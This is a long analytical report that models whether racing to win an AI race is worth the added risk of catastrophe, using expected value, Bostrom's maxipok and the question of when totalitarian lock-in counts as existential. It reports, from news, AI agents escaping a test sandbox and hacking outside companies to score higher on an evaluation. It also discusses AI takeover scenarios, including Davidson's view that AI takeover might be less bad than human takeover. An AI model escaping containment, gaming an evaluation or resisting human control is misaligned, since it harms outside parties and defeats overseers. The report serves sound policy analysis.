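# Risk aversion, maxipok and moral uncertainty in weighing an AI race winner against catastrophe

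## What does racing for a preferred winner put at stake?

An AI race is a competition between companies or countries to build the most capable AI systems first. In 2026 people mostly use the phrase for the contest between the United States and China to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans in nearly every field. Racing reduces safety, because developers in a hurry have less time to test a system and find out whether it will do what they want. Many supporters of racing accept this because they think it matters a great deal who arrives first.

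The *preferred side* is the actor that the chooser wants to reach advanced AI first, and the *rival* is the actor that may do so instead. *Racing* means giving up some safety to move faster and win, and *restraint* means declining to do so. Racing makes the preferred side more likely to win, but it also makes it more likely that nobody wins because humanity dies out or permanently loses control to AI.

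Whether racing is a good trade depends on how much it raises the preferred side's chance of winning, how much it raises the risk of catastrophe, and a value judgement about how bad the rival's victory would be. It also depends on how a person ought to choose when the outcome is uncertain. The standard answer is to maximize expected value, and this report compares the alternatives against it.

### The argument for getting there first

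Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, he argued that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage, and that the United States therefore has to win. Military advantage alone would not obviously justify gambling with human survival. The weightier premise is that the winner's rule could be permanent. *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the worry that a stable totalitarian regime over the whole world might become possible if China got there first. Superintelligent police and soldiers might let such a regime last indefinitely, unlike past tyrannies.

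In 2026, American officials gave a shorter version of the argument for racing. President Donald Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI wins" (Reuters, quoted in Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). He repeated the remark in November after meeting Xi Jinping, replacing "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence, his administration's new name for AI (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). That same week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent claimed that dangerous AI-based attacks come from Chinese models and that the best protection is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the country would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium.

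None of this amounts to a rejection of all safety rules. Trump also told a reporter that he was open to "reasonable" regulation, provided that it did not destroy trillions of dollars of value, and he and Xi agreed that humans should take part in any military decision made with AI. (The two governments put nothing about that agreement in writing, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out.)

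Some AI developers share the premise about the rival. In a July statement that Willison (2026) quotes, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, stressed the risk that authoritarian governments would build more powerful models than America's. Two months later he published the year's most prominent argument for slowing down.

### The argument for slowing down

More than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies have signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public statement from July. It says that these companies believe they could be close to automating AI research itself, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It also says that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. An early copy lists 1,171 signatories, and the count had reached 1,386 when Pielemeier (2026), in *Converging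 Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, compared the statement with three newer open letters, which are mostly about independent evaluation and human rights and less about speed.

The signatories' request is modest. They want the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes this as asking for working brakes without demanding that anyone apply them yet.

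An incident that came to light in July made the worry concrete. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who usually favours acceleration, said afterwards that development might have to slow so that society could harden itself.

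Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warned that not building the technology may simply leave it to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast is reckless. He had become more cautious because AI had been helping to build the next generation of AI since about the summer and progress had sped up drastically, and because of the OpenAI incident. He worried that within 6–12 months a more capable but no better behaved swarm of agents could take over much of the internet.

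His plan has three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He thought a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. But he argued that an extra year or two spent on alignment (getting AI systems to reliably pursue what people intend) could now greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

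But Amodei also wrote, in a passage quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian regimes, above all the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow down more than that, the rival pulls ahead.

Others have since gone further. In a September statement on the New York State Assembly's site (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws said that the laboratories jointly pacing their work was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. In November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned against a "handover" of society to AI. Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by demanding a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

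Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reports that Chinese experts think both American camps want to contain China. The article appeared in *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in that reading, but the experts are at least half right about Trump and Amodei. The two agree on which side they want to win but disagree about how much danger the speed adds, and a small model can locate that kind of disagreement.

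### Three outcomes

The model has three possible outcomes. A win for the preferred side has value 1, a catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI) has value 0, and a win for the rival without catastrophe has value *v*.

Assigning 1 to the preferred winner's world and 0 to extinction only sets the scale. The moral and political judgement is all in the choice of v. Someone who sets v at 0.9 thinks the rival's world would be nearly as good as the preferred one, while at 0.1 it would be hardly better than extinction. Someone who thinks the rival's world would be worse than extinction would make v negative.

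Catastrophe here is narrower than *existential catastrophe*, a term from philosophical work on the long-term future. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, counts a risk as existential if it could end Earth-originating intelligent life early, or drastically and permanently destroy its potential. A global totalitarian regime that never ended would therefore be an existential catastrophe, even if billions of people lived under it. So the rival's victory might itself be an existential catastrophe, if the most pessimistic forecasts about it are right. In the model, it is separate from extinction and AI takeover so that anyone who believes those forecasts has to say so openly, by assigning a low v.

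*Lock-in* occurs when values, institutions or a distribution of power enter a state they are extremely unlikely to leave. *Beyond Existential Risk* treats the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans in all areas) as a key moment for lock-in, particularly if people hand control to AI in the process. Decisions about a world government, the legal rights of digital minds or the ownership of resources in space could also become permanent then.

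Proponents of racing care so much about who wins because lock-in would make the winner's flaws permanent. Without lock-in, later generations could repair the damage from a bad victory, and v would rise towards 1 over a long enough future. But lock-in does not by itself make v low, since a rival could lock in a world that is mediocre, or even quite good.

### The condition for racing

The *expected value* of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Four numbers describe the probabilities here:

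- p is the chance of catastrophe under restraint.
- e is what racing adds to that chance.
- q is the preferred side's chance of winning under restraint, if there is no catastrophe.
- d is what racing adds to that chance.

Under restraint the world avoids catastrophe with probability 1 − p. A world that does so is worth q × 1 + (1 − q) × v on average. Hence:

Expected value of restraint = (1 − p) · [q + (1 − q)·v]

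Racing shrinks the chance of avoiding catastrophe and improves the odds inside the bracket:

Expected value of racing = (1 − p − e) · [(q + d) + (1 − q − d)·v]

The second bracket equals the first plus d·(1 − v), because every point of probability that moves from the rival to the preferred side gains 1 − v. Subtracting restraint from racing, most terms cancel and this remains:

(1 − p − e)·d·(1 − v) − e·[q + (1 − q)·v]

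So racing has the higher expected value exactly when

**(1 − p − e)·d·(1 − v) > e·(q + (1 − q)·v)**

The left side is the gain from a better winner, multiplied by 1 − p − e because the gain occurs only if there is no catastrophe. The right side is the expected loss from the added danger. Racing raises the probability of catastrophe by e, and each future lost this way would have had, on average, the value of a future without catastrophe under restraint.

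*Beyond Existential Risk* splits the value of any action in the same way. An action's existential impact is the part that comes from changing the probability of existential catastrophe, and its trajectory impact is the part that comes from changing how good the future is without one. On this account, racing has a positive trajectory impact and a negative existential impact. The two splits match exactly only if the rival's victory does not itself count as existential catastrophe. The essay argues against maxipok, Nick Bostrom's rule of thumb to maximize the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe.

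### A worked example

Suppose that restraint carries a 10% chance of catastrophe (p) and that, without catastrophe, the preferred side wins 50% of the time (q). Racing raises the chance of catastrophe by 5 points (e), to 15%, and the preferred side's chance of winning without catastrophe by 20 points (d), to 70%. Multiplying each side's chance of winning without catastrophe by the chance of avoiding catastrophe gives its overall chance of winning.

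| Outcome | Value | Under restraint | Under racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred side wins | 1 | 45% | 59.5% |
| Rival wins | v | 45% | 25.5% |
| Catastrophe | 0 | 10% | 15% |

Racing lowers the probability of a rival victory by 19.5 percentage points. It raises the probability of a victory for the preferred side by 14.5 points and the probability of catastrophe by 5 points. Racing therefore changes expected value by 0.145 − 0.195·v, which is a gain only if v is below about 0.74.

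| v | Restraint | Racing | Racing minus restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.225 | 0.4675 | +0.2425 |
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.595 | +0.145 |
| 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.7225 | +0.0475 |
| 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.799 | −0.011 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | −0.05 |

Racing is better by 0.0475 at v = 0.5 but worse by 0.011 at v = 0.8. It stops being better when v reaches 0.145 / 0.195, or about 0.74.

The 0.74 threshold means that, out of every four rival victories that racing prevents, roughly three turn into the outcome the chooser wanted and one turns into the end of human control. Someone who maximizes expected value should race only if that gamble beats letting the rival win. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if the rival's world would keep more than 74% of the value of the preferred one, which is a high bar. Racing still has the higher expected value for someone who thinks the rival's world would keep 70%,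 a rather mild view of an adversary.

The numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured e or d, and published guesses about catastrophe do not come in this form. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns*. The example's 10% and 15% both fall within that range, but Hinton's figure does not distinguish a world that races from one that holds back.

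For this choice, the baseline probability of doom, which people argue about a great deal, matters much less than how much racing changes it. Tripling p to 30%, with everything else fixed, lowers the threshold only from 0.74 to 0.68. Doubling e to 10 points lowers it to 0.52, and halving d to 10 points lowers it to 0.55.

### How much does racing change who wins?

*If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, bears directly on d. It argues that Chinese laboratories get much of their speed from following closely behind American ones, for example through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It therefore disputes the common intuition that if America slows down, China will carry on at the same speed and eventually overtake it.

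The analysis puts China about 6–7 months behind at present, and 13–14 months behind if its companies could not learn from American models. If American companies held new models back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would also lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or automated research would reduce the American lead more, by a substantial part but not all of it, by the article's estimate.

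If that is right, restraint gives up less than its critics suppose, and d is small. With d at 5 points, the threshold in the running example falls to about 0.26. When d is below roughly 3 points, racing is the better choice only if v is negative, meaning that the rival's victory is worse than catastrophe.

The estimates rest on thin evidence, as the article acknowledges about distillation in particular. They also give the lead in months, which is not enough to determine the probability of winning. If AI begins to improve itself quickly, a lead of a few months might decide the race or make no difference.

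### How bad is the rival's victory?

The case for a low v has had less scrutiny than its importance would suggest. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds Amodei's claim about the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last. He also asks how a slightly better model would produce military domination, when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also count.

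His sharpest question is why we should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh all those other factors.

That question ties together two inputs that the model treats as separate. The rival's victory is worst if superintelligence gives its owner control of the world. In that scenario, losing control of the system would also be most dangerous, and haste would be most likely to lead to it. A chooser who lowers v because AI will be overwhelmingly powerful should probably raise p and e for the same reason. In the running example, a v of 0.3 supports racing if e is 5 points, but not if e is above about 16 points.

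### When a lead makes everyone safer

The model assumes that catastrophe is equally likely whoever leads. Aschenbrenner would reject this. He argued that only a healthy lead would give the democratic allies a margin of error in the dangerous period around superintelligence, and that only American leadership offers a realistic path to an agreement to prevent its spread. If he is right, and a lead lowers the total risk at least as much as the hurry raises it, then e is zero or negative. Racing then improves the odds of the right winner without making catastrophe more likely, so there is no conflict between seeking that winner and avoiding catastrophe, provided that a future without catastrophe is worth having on average.

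Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 6% if the preferred side leads and 14% if the rival does, and that under restraint each is equally likely to lead. The average risk is again 10%. Racing that raises the preferred side's chance of leading to 70% lowers the average to 8.4%, but if the hurry adds 5 points whichever side leads, the total rises to 13.4%. Even if the preferred side were perfectly safe and the rival's risk were 20%, the same shift would lower the average by only 4 points, less than the hurry adds. A more careful leader can therefore reduce the conflict between racing and avoiding catastrophe, but not remove it, unless the hurry adds little risk or the lead does more than change who is in front.

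That something more would be time, because a side that is far enough ahead can stop to fix problems without losing its place. Amodei too wants democracies to keep as large a lead as possible for the "breathing room". But a lead lowers the risk in this way only if the leader eventually uses it to slow down. Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough to do so, and nobody had a clear answer. Judging by the policies, the working assumption seemed to be that a larger lead is always better. Under that policy, the leader never pauses and so never gets the safety benefit that was supposed to bring e down to zero.

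## What follows from maximizing the chance of an acceptable outcome?

A chooser who maximizes expected value has to judge fairly precisely how good the rival's world would be, because the better option in the running example changes when v passes 0.74. Under maxipok, the chooser only has to sort the possible outcomes into acceptable ones and existential catastrophes, then take whichever option makes an acceptable outcome more likely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the rule in 2002, and in 2003 he published the argument that best explains why anyone would follow it.

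### Why losing the future is worse than delaying it

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with an apparent case for hurrying. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If about 10 billion people could live around each star, settling them all would allow a population of 10²³. Every century of delay means losing about that many potential lives, or more than ten trillion per second. Bostrom's less cautious estimate, which counts simulated minds running on computers powered by the stars, is about 10²⁹ per second. He assumed that most of these lives would be worth living. A utilitarian, who wants the largest possible total of well-being, would then seem to have an overwhelming reason to speed up technology.

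But humanity might never settle the stars, which would be a far greater loss than settling them late. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people today could realistically change the date of settlement by years or decades. If a future would last a billion years and be about equally good throughout, delaying it by one year loses a billionth of its value. Raising the chance that it never happens by one percentage point loses a hundredth of its value in expectation, as much as a delay of 10 million years. Bostrom therefore judged that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. He concluded that utilitarians could follow the simpler rule "Minimize existential risk!" instead of trying to maximize expected utility.

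At that rate, the five percentage points of risk that racing adds in the running example are as bad as a delay of 50 million years. The ordinary benefits of getting advanced AI sooner, such as earlier cures or faster growth, could not come close to justifying that added risk. The extra year or two that Amodei wants for alignment would do almost no harm.

However, this argument weighs risk against delay, whereas most supporters of racing worry about who wins. The winner could affect how good every one of those billion years is. A longer future then no longer strengthens the case for safety, because it increases the loss from a bad winner in the same proportion as the loss from extinction. If v is 0.5, a permanent victory for the rival destroys half the value of the future, which is the same expected loss as a 50% risk of losing all of it. So Bostrom's simplification works for the AI race only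 if who wins makes little difference to the future's value, or if victory by the wrong side itself counts as an existential catastrophe.

The case for maxipok also depends on caring about people who do not exist yet. Bostrom thought that many views besides utilitarianism would support his conclusion, as long as they don't discount well-being because it comes later or give one person's welfare less weight because many others are happy. He discussed one exception at length, the person-affecting view, on which extinction is bad only because of what it does to people who live anyway. If nobody now alive will live long enough to enjoy a settled galaxy, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them. Bostrom placed that loss in the same broad range as world poverty or disease. If some of them might live that long, they could lose a great deal through extinction, but also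 through delay, since they could die of old age before the technology arrives. A person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to weigh speed against safety, and might see a benefit in racing even if the two sides were equally good.

### The rule and its limits

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) offers maxipok as at best a rule of thumb, because preventing global disasters is not the only moral aim. Bostrom meant it to help people set priorities and stop spreading their efforts over "feel-good projects".

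Bostrom repeated the rule in 2013 in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. The version in *Beyond Existential Risk* applies to someone "pursuing the impartial good". But most of the people who decide whether to race have other duties as well. A president has special duties to the country's citizens, and a chief executive to the company's owners. Maxipok is a rule for doing what is best for humanity as a whole, so it may not settle what they should do.

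Bostrom described maxipok as a kind of satisficing rule, meaning that it sets a standard for what is good enough and ignores differences above it. Maxipok also ignores differences below the standard. He contrasted it with maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Nobody can reduce existential risk to zero, so under maximin, he noted, we should act as though extinction were certain. Maximin also can't distinguish racing from restraint in the running example, because each can end in any of the three outcomes and their worst cases are therefore identical. Maxipok can distinguish them because it takes account of how likely the outcomes are.

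### Maxipok in the running example

Catastrophe is clearly unacceptable. If we assume for now that the preferred side's victory is clearly acceptable, the answer depends on whether the chooser counts the rival's victory as acceptable too.

| Is the rival's victory acceptable? | Chance of an acceptable outcome under restraint | Under racing | Better option under maxipok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 90% | 85% | Restraint |
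| No | 45% | 59.5% | Racing |

If the rival's victory is acceptable, so is every future without catastrophe. The chance of an acceptable outcome is then 1 − p under restraint and 1 − p − e under racing, so racing is worse whenever e is above zero, however likely each side is to win. With p at 10% and e at 5%, restraint gives a 90% chance of an acceptable outcome, and racing gives 85% even if it guarantees victory for the preferred side.

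If the rival's victory is unacceptable, only the preferred side's victory passes, and racing is better when

(1 − p − e)·(q + d) > (1 − p)·q

In the running example, this holds as long as racing adds at least 3 percentage points to the preferred side's chance of winning. It adds 20, so racing is better by a wide margin.

These are the answers that expected value gives if v is rounded up to 1 when the rival's world is acceptable and down to 0 when it is not. The rounding can change the verdict in either direction. Suppose v is 0.5 and the chooser considers the rival's world acceptable. Maxipok favours restraint, although racing has the higher expected value, 0.7225 against 0.675. Suppose instead that v is 0.8 but the chooser will accept only their own side's victory. Maxipok then favours racing, although restraint has the higher expected value, 0.81 against 0.799.

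The second chooser applies a much stricter standard than Bostrom's. A world that keeps 80% of the preferred world's value has not suffered a drastic loss of potential. But talk of a race encourages people to sort outcomes into wins and losses, because everyone except the winner loses a race.

The two rules would always agree in this example if the bar for an acceptable outcome were a v of 0.74. That would be a coincidence, because 0.74 depends on the example's particular numbers. If ChinaTalk is right that slowing down would shrink America's lead only a little, and d is only 5 points, the figure falls to 0.26, but a fixed definition of existential catastrophe would not change with it. The bar also means that a tiny difference in v can reverse maxipok's advice. If the bar is 0.3, two people who put v at 0.29 and 0.31 get opposite advice, even though they agree about almost everything. With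 the example's original numbers, expected value gives both the same advice, to race.

### Does arriving sooner reduce other risks?

The e in these calculations has to cover existential risk from every source, and Bostrom thought faster AI might lower some of it. In 2002 he wrote that getting superintelligence early would be desirable because it could help with other dangers, such as those from nanotechnology, and that people would have to face the risks of superintelligence at some point anyway. He also thought that technologies that help attackers and defenders equally could improve security if responsible countries developed them first. A follower of maxipok could therefore favour racing without deciding whether the rival's victory is acceptable, if getting AI earlier removed more risk than rushing added.

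The delay caused by restraint would cancel its benefit only if the risk from other sources were high. If restraint delays advanced AI by two years, the other dangers would have to add up to about 2.5% a year to offset the 5 percentage points of risk that restraint removes. At that rate, humanity would have less than a one-in-ten chance of lasting a century without help from AI. Bostrom estimated the total chance of existential disaster at 25% or more, including the risk from AI.

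### If the chooser cannot classify the rival's victory

Few people can be certain whether a rival's victory would be acceptable, because the winning regime might soften, collapse or become permanent. Let r be the probability that a rival's victory turns out acceptable. The chance of an acceptable outcome is 45% + 45%·r under restraint and 59.5% + 25.5%·r under racing. Racing is better if r is below 0.145 / 0.195, or about 0.74.

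This is the same threshold as in the expected value calculation, with a probability in place of a value. Someone who follows maxipok should race only if a rival's victory has more than about a 26% chance of being an existential catastrophe. They don't need to estimate how good the acceptable outcomes are, but they still have to estimate the chance of catastrophe, which is hard.

The preferred side's victory might also turn out badly. If it has a 90% chance of being acceptable, the threshold for r drops to 0.67, and racing is better only if the rival's victory has more than a 33% chance of being an existential catastrophe. The case for racing depends on the difference between the two sides, so listing the dangers of the rival's system is not enough.

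### When is a bad regime an existential catastrophe?

A disaster that falls short of extinction is existential only if the damage is both permanent and drastic. Bostrom gave a decade-long Nazi-style Reich as an example of damage that is not permanent. He called this an "endurable" risk because humanity could eventually recover, but added that endurable does not mean acceptable or minor.

A world government that never fell could be an existential catastrophe. One of Bostrom's categories, the "crunch", includes a regime that uses surveillance or mind control to protect itself from revolt and then permanently stops technological progress. Another, the "shriek", covers a technologically advanced world that contains only a sliver of what would have been possible and desirable. He describes a route to a shriek that is close to what supporters of racing fear, in which a small group controls the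 first superintelligence, chooses its goals, and uses it to take over the world. He wrote that whether the result would be an existential catastrophe depended on the group's values.

Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, gave such regimes a more prominent place in *The precipice* (2020). He distinguishes three kinds of existential catastrophe: extinction, the unrecoverable collapse of civilization, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization survives but is locked into a terrible form "with little or no value". In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, he described "a world in chains", where a totalitarian regime has gained global power and forced people into extremely constrained lives. According to an EA Forum summary, he further divides dystopias by whether none, some or most of their inhabitants want them. A dictatorship that some want and the rest endure is an enforced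 dystopia.

So both philosophers think that permanent totalitarianism can be an existential catastrophe, but only if the future also loses most of what made it valuable. Consider a permanent one-party world state that censors the press and jails its opponents, while billions of people live long, comfortable lives with their families. Many people would call this a terrible injustice and still think it far better than extinction. Whether it counts as an existential catastrophe depends partly on how good a future one thought possible. If humanity could otherwise have achieved something thousands of times better, it would have lost nearly all its potential even in this fairly comfortable world. Someone with more modest hopes could give this world a v of 0.5. Bostrom conceded the general point when he wrote that we cannot tell which scenarios are shrieks unless we know what is desirable.

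In a chapter that he quotes on Econlib (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan guessed that there was a 5% probability that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. His estimate covers every route to such a government and predates current AI.

Suppose, generously to racing, that Caplan's entire 5% came from rival victories in the AI race. Under restraint the rival wins 45% of the time, so about 11% of its victories would lead to such a regime, well short of the 26% that maxipok requires. The chance of an acceptable outcome would be 85% under restraint and about 82% under racing. Someone who expects superintelligent police and soldiers can reasonably reject Caplan's figure as too low, but would need to more than double it for maxipok to favor racing.

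Caplan also argued that people who turn to world government to deal with global catastrophic risks could easily pave the way for totalitarianism, which he considered the greater threat. *Pacing the Frontier* did not ask for world government. But if restraint worked only under a global authority strong enough to police every data centre, that authority might become the permanent tyranny that supporters of racing want to avoid. In the running example, restraint leads by just 5 points if the rival's victory is acceptable, and an enforcement system with more than a 5-point risk of permanent tyranny would eliminate that lead.

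### From winning the race to ruling forever

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American policy circles came to believe, after the release of ChatGPT, that whoever reached artificial general intelligence first would seize lasting dominance. But winning the race would be far from enough to secure permanent rule. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the EA Forum, explains that a lasting regime would first have to dominate a substantial part of the world and then entrench that dominance. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* likewise treats dominating the world and lasting forever as separate questions. For maxipok to count the outcome as a catastrophe, the world that the regime locks in must also have little value.

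Suppose that each of these three steps has a 60% chance, given the ones before it. A rival's victory then has about a 22% chance of becoming an existential catastrophe, and restraint is better in the running example. If each step has a 70% chance, the product is about 34%, and racing is better. Maxipok can therefore favor restraint even for someone who thinks each step is more likely than not. But a modest change in the estimates can reverse the result, so someone who is honest about their uncertainty may not know which option maxipok favors.

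The first step is less secure than the slogans suggest, because a lead becomes dominance only if the leader does something drastic with it in time. *Winning Arms Races*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, considers what America would do with a one-year lead over China. It could hack China's AI programs, seek a ban backed by air strikes, share the technology, or enjoy a year of fast growth until China caught up. A rival that finished first would face the same choice.

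The history of totalitarian regimes offers some comfort about the second step. Caplan wrote in an earlier Econlib post (2005) that the best thing one could say about the main totalitarian regimes was that they did not last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. China under Deng Xiaoping allowed people to resume fairly normal lives after Mao's death. However, both of Caplan's turning points followed the death of a leader, and a regime run with advanced AI might not depend on one person's lifespan. A regime that starts out temporary can also become permanent. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a dictator who secures power for ten years, uses the time to find ways of holding on for another twenty, and reaches artificial general intelligence within those twenty, which makes permanent a rule that would otherwise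 have ended.

This step matters a lot because, on Bostrom's scale, even very long tyrannies count for almost nothing if they end. If a thousand years of totalitarian rule counts as a thousand years lost, followed by full recovery, then at 10 million years per percentage point of existential risk, avoiding it would justify an added risk of only about one in a million. Many people will find that hard to accept, given what such a regime would do to everyone living under it. Their objection is to judging everything by its effect on the very long run, so it applies to the whole argument for maxipok. But anyone who accepts Bostrom's reasoning can't justify 5 percentage points of extra risk by the horrors of temporary rule, and would have to argue that the rule would be permanent.

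### Would most victors leave a good future?

Even permanent rule by the wrong people might turn out well. The most developed argument for this, which *Beyond Existential Risk* sets out before criticizing it, is about what people do when they have far more resources than they could want for themselves. It represents a person's preferences as

U = f(x) + g(y)

where x is what the person spends on self-interest and y is what they spend on moral aims. The first part levels off, because a tenth palace adds less than the first. The second part keeps growing at roughly the same rate, because saving a second million lives is about as good as saving the first. Economists call such preferences quasilinear.

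A ruler who cares very little about others might have f(x) = ln x for self-interest and g(y) = y/1000 for moral aims. The first unit spent on self-interest is then worth a thousand times as much to this ruler as a unit spent on moral aims. Each further unit spent on self-interest is worth less, and after 1,000 units it is worth no more than a unit of moral spending. A ruler with 1,000 units or fewer would therefore spend everything on self-interest, while one with a million would spend 1,000 on self-interest and the other 99.9% on moral aims. Advanced technology could make a global ruler immensely rich, so a weak wish to do good might be enough, and people with no such wish are supposedly rare.

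This argument has two serious problems. First, some selfish desires may never level off, such as the desire to live as long as possible or to collect as many star systems as possible. Second, a ruler's moral aims may be mistaken. Someone who sincerely believes that the best use of a galaxy is to fill it with temples to their god will spend almost everything on temples. Even a mildly fanatical ruler would devote nearly everything to the cause, for the same mathematical reason that a mildly decent one would be generous. People also tend to fear the rival's ideology most, so the argument is weakest in the case where supporters of racing most need an answer.

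It does not have to succeed completely to matter for maxipok, though. Suppose the victor puts a tenth of the available resources to good use and wastes the rest, making v 0.1. If the bar for an acceptable outcome is just above worthlessness, that world passes and maxipok favours restraint, even though racing has the higher expected value by about 0.13. That gap is much bigger than in the earlier cases where the two rules disagreed. The lower the bar, the more value a follower of maxipok may have to give up for those 5 points of safety.

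A more practical reason to expect a tolerable result is that states do not always impose their own system on others. One commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *China won't win the AI race*, called authoritarianism mostly a domestic question. That is a fair point about a rival that becomes the strongest of several powers, but it offers little reassurance about one that rules the whole world, because everyone would then live under its domestic system.

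### Is a human tyrant better than a hostile AI?

All of this assumes that losing control to AI is at least as bad as losing the race. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, doubts a related assumption. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), which he presents as a rough research note, he leans towards thinking that AI seizing power would be less bad than a person or small group using AI to seize it.

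Davidson starts from the view that current AI systems are kinder and more honest than most people. Evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty, while developers train AI to be helpful and can monitor it far more closely. But the relevant comparison is between an AI that takes over and a human who does. If an AI took over, its training would have failed in at least one important respect, and its values could be very strange. Davidson thinks the failure might lie mainly in the AI's willingness to accept human control, and that many of the good values its developers intended could survive. A human who seized the world would probably be unusually power-hungry, and might also be vengeful or sadistic. In the human's favor, he notes that someone whose power was secure would have less reason to mistreat people, and that future AI may get most of its training from automated tasks that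 reward productivity rather than kindness.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that several people had already compared the two and concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation. Davidson's case also relies heavily on today's systems being a good guide to much more capable ones, and the OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environment are a reason to doubt that assumption.

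If he is right, the effect on the race depends on which human would hold power. Suppose that every catastrophe in the running example is an AI takeover, and that such a world has a 30% chance of being acceptable after all. The extra risk from racing then lowers the chance of an acceptable outcome by less, so racing is better under maxipok if r is below 0.82 instead of 0.74. But Davidson was writing about people who seize power, and they could come from the preferred side as easily as from the rival. If the preferred side's victory also has only an 80% chance of being acceptable, because a president or chief executive might use the winning system to take over, the threshold drops from 0.82 to 0.67. Davidson says little in his note about a country that wins under its existing institutions, which is a different case from a person who overthrows them.

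His point about cruelty raises a harder problem for maxipok. A tyrant who tortured enemies indefinitely could make the future worse than extinction, but maxipok treats that future and a painless end to humanity as equally unacceptable. Suppose that v is −0.5 and racing adds only 2 points to the preferred side's chance of winning. If the rival's victory counts as unacceptable, maxipok favours restraint, which gives a 45% chance of an acceptable outcome, compared with 44.2% for racing. Expected value favours racing, by 0.238 to 0.225, because racing makes the rival's victory less likely and extinction more likely, and at this v extinction is less bad.

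## Are futures close to all-or-nothing?

Maxipok sorts possible futures into two groups and ignores differences within each. This does little harm if futures fall into two groups anyway, with hardly any in between. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, and Guive Assadi call that assumption *Dichotomy* in their January 2026 essay *Beyond Existential Risk*. They argue that maxipok depends on this assumption and that the arguments for it are weak.

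Nick Beckstead had made a similar point in 2013 in *A Proposed Adjustment to the Astronomical Waste Argument*, which drew attention to changes in civilization's long-run trajectory that fall short of existential catastrophe. Bostrom replied the same year. The dispute matters for the AI race because, if futures are close to all-or-nothing, a rival's world would be either close to worthless or close to as good as the preferred one. Otherwise, it could be worth about half as much.

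### Why maxipok needs Dichotomy

If Dichotomy is true, the probability distribution over the future's value has one peak near zero, another at some high positive value, and almost nothing between them. Dichotomy also means that no action we take can move the future into that gap. Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely scenarios "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", and less useful if they vary continuously.

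MacAskill and Assadi test maxipok by restating it as the claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best at reducing existential risk. Dichotomy supports this claim if we also assume, as they do, that people can meaningfully change the chance of landing in the low cluster and that the differences within a cluster are tiny compared with the distance between clusters.

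Suppose two people both put v at 0.5. One is certain that the rival's world would be half as good as the preferred one, and considers that acceptable. The other thinks the rival's world is equally likely to be worthless or just as good as the preferred one.

| Reason for v = 0.5 | Chance of an acceptable outcome under restraint | Under racing | Maxipok | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly half as good | 90% | 85% | Restraint | Racing |
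| Even chance of full value or none | 67.5% | 72.25% | Racing | Racing |

If Dichotomy is true, only the second person's view makes sense. A v of 0.5 then means we are unsure which cluster the rival's world belongs to, and maxipok handles that uncertainty correctly. Maxipok goes wrong when the rival's world would in fact have middling value.

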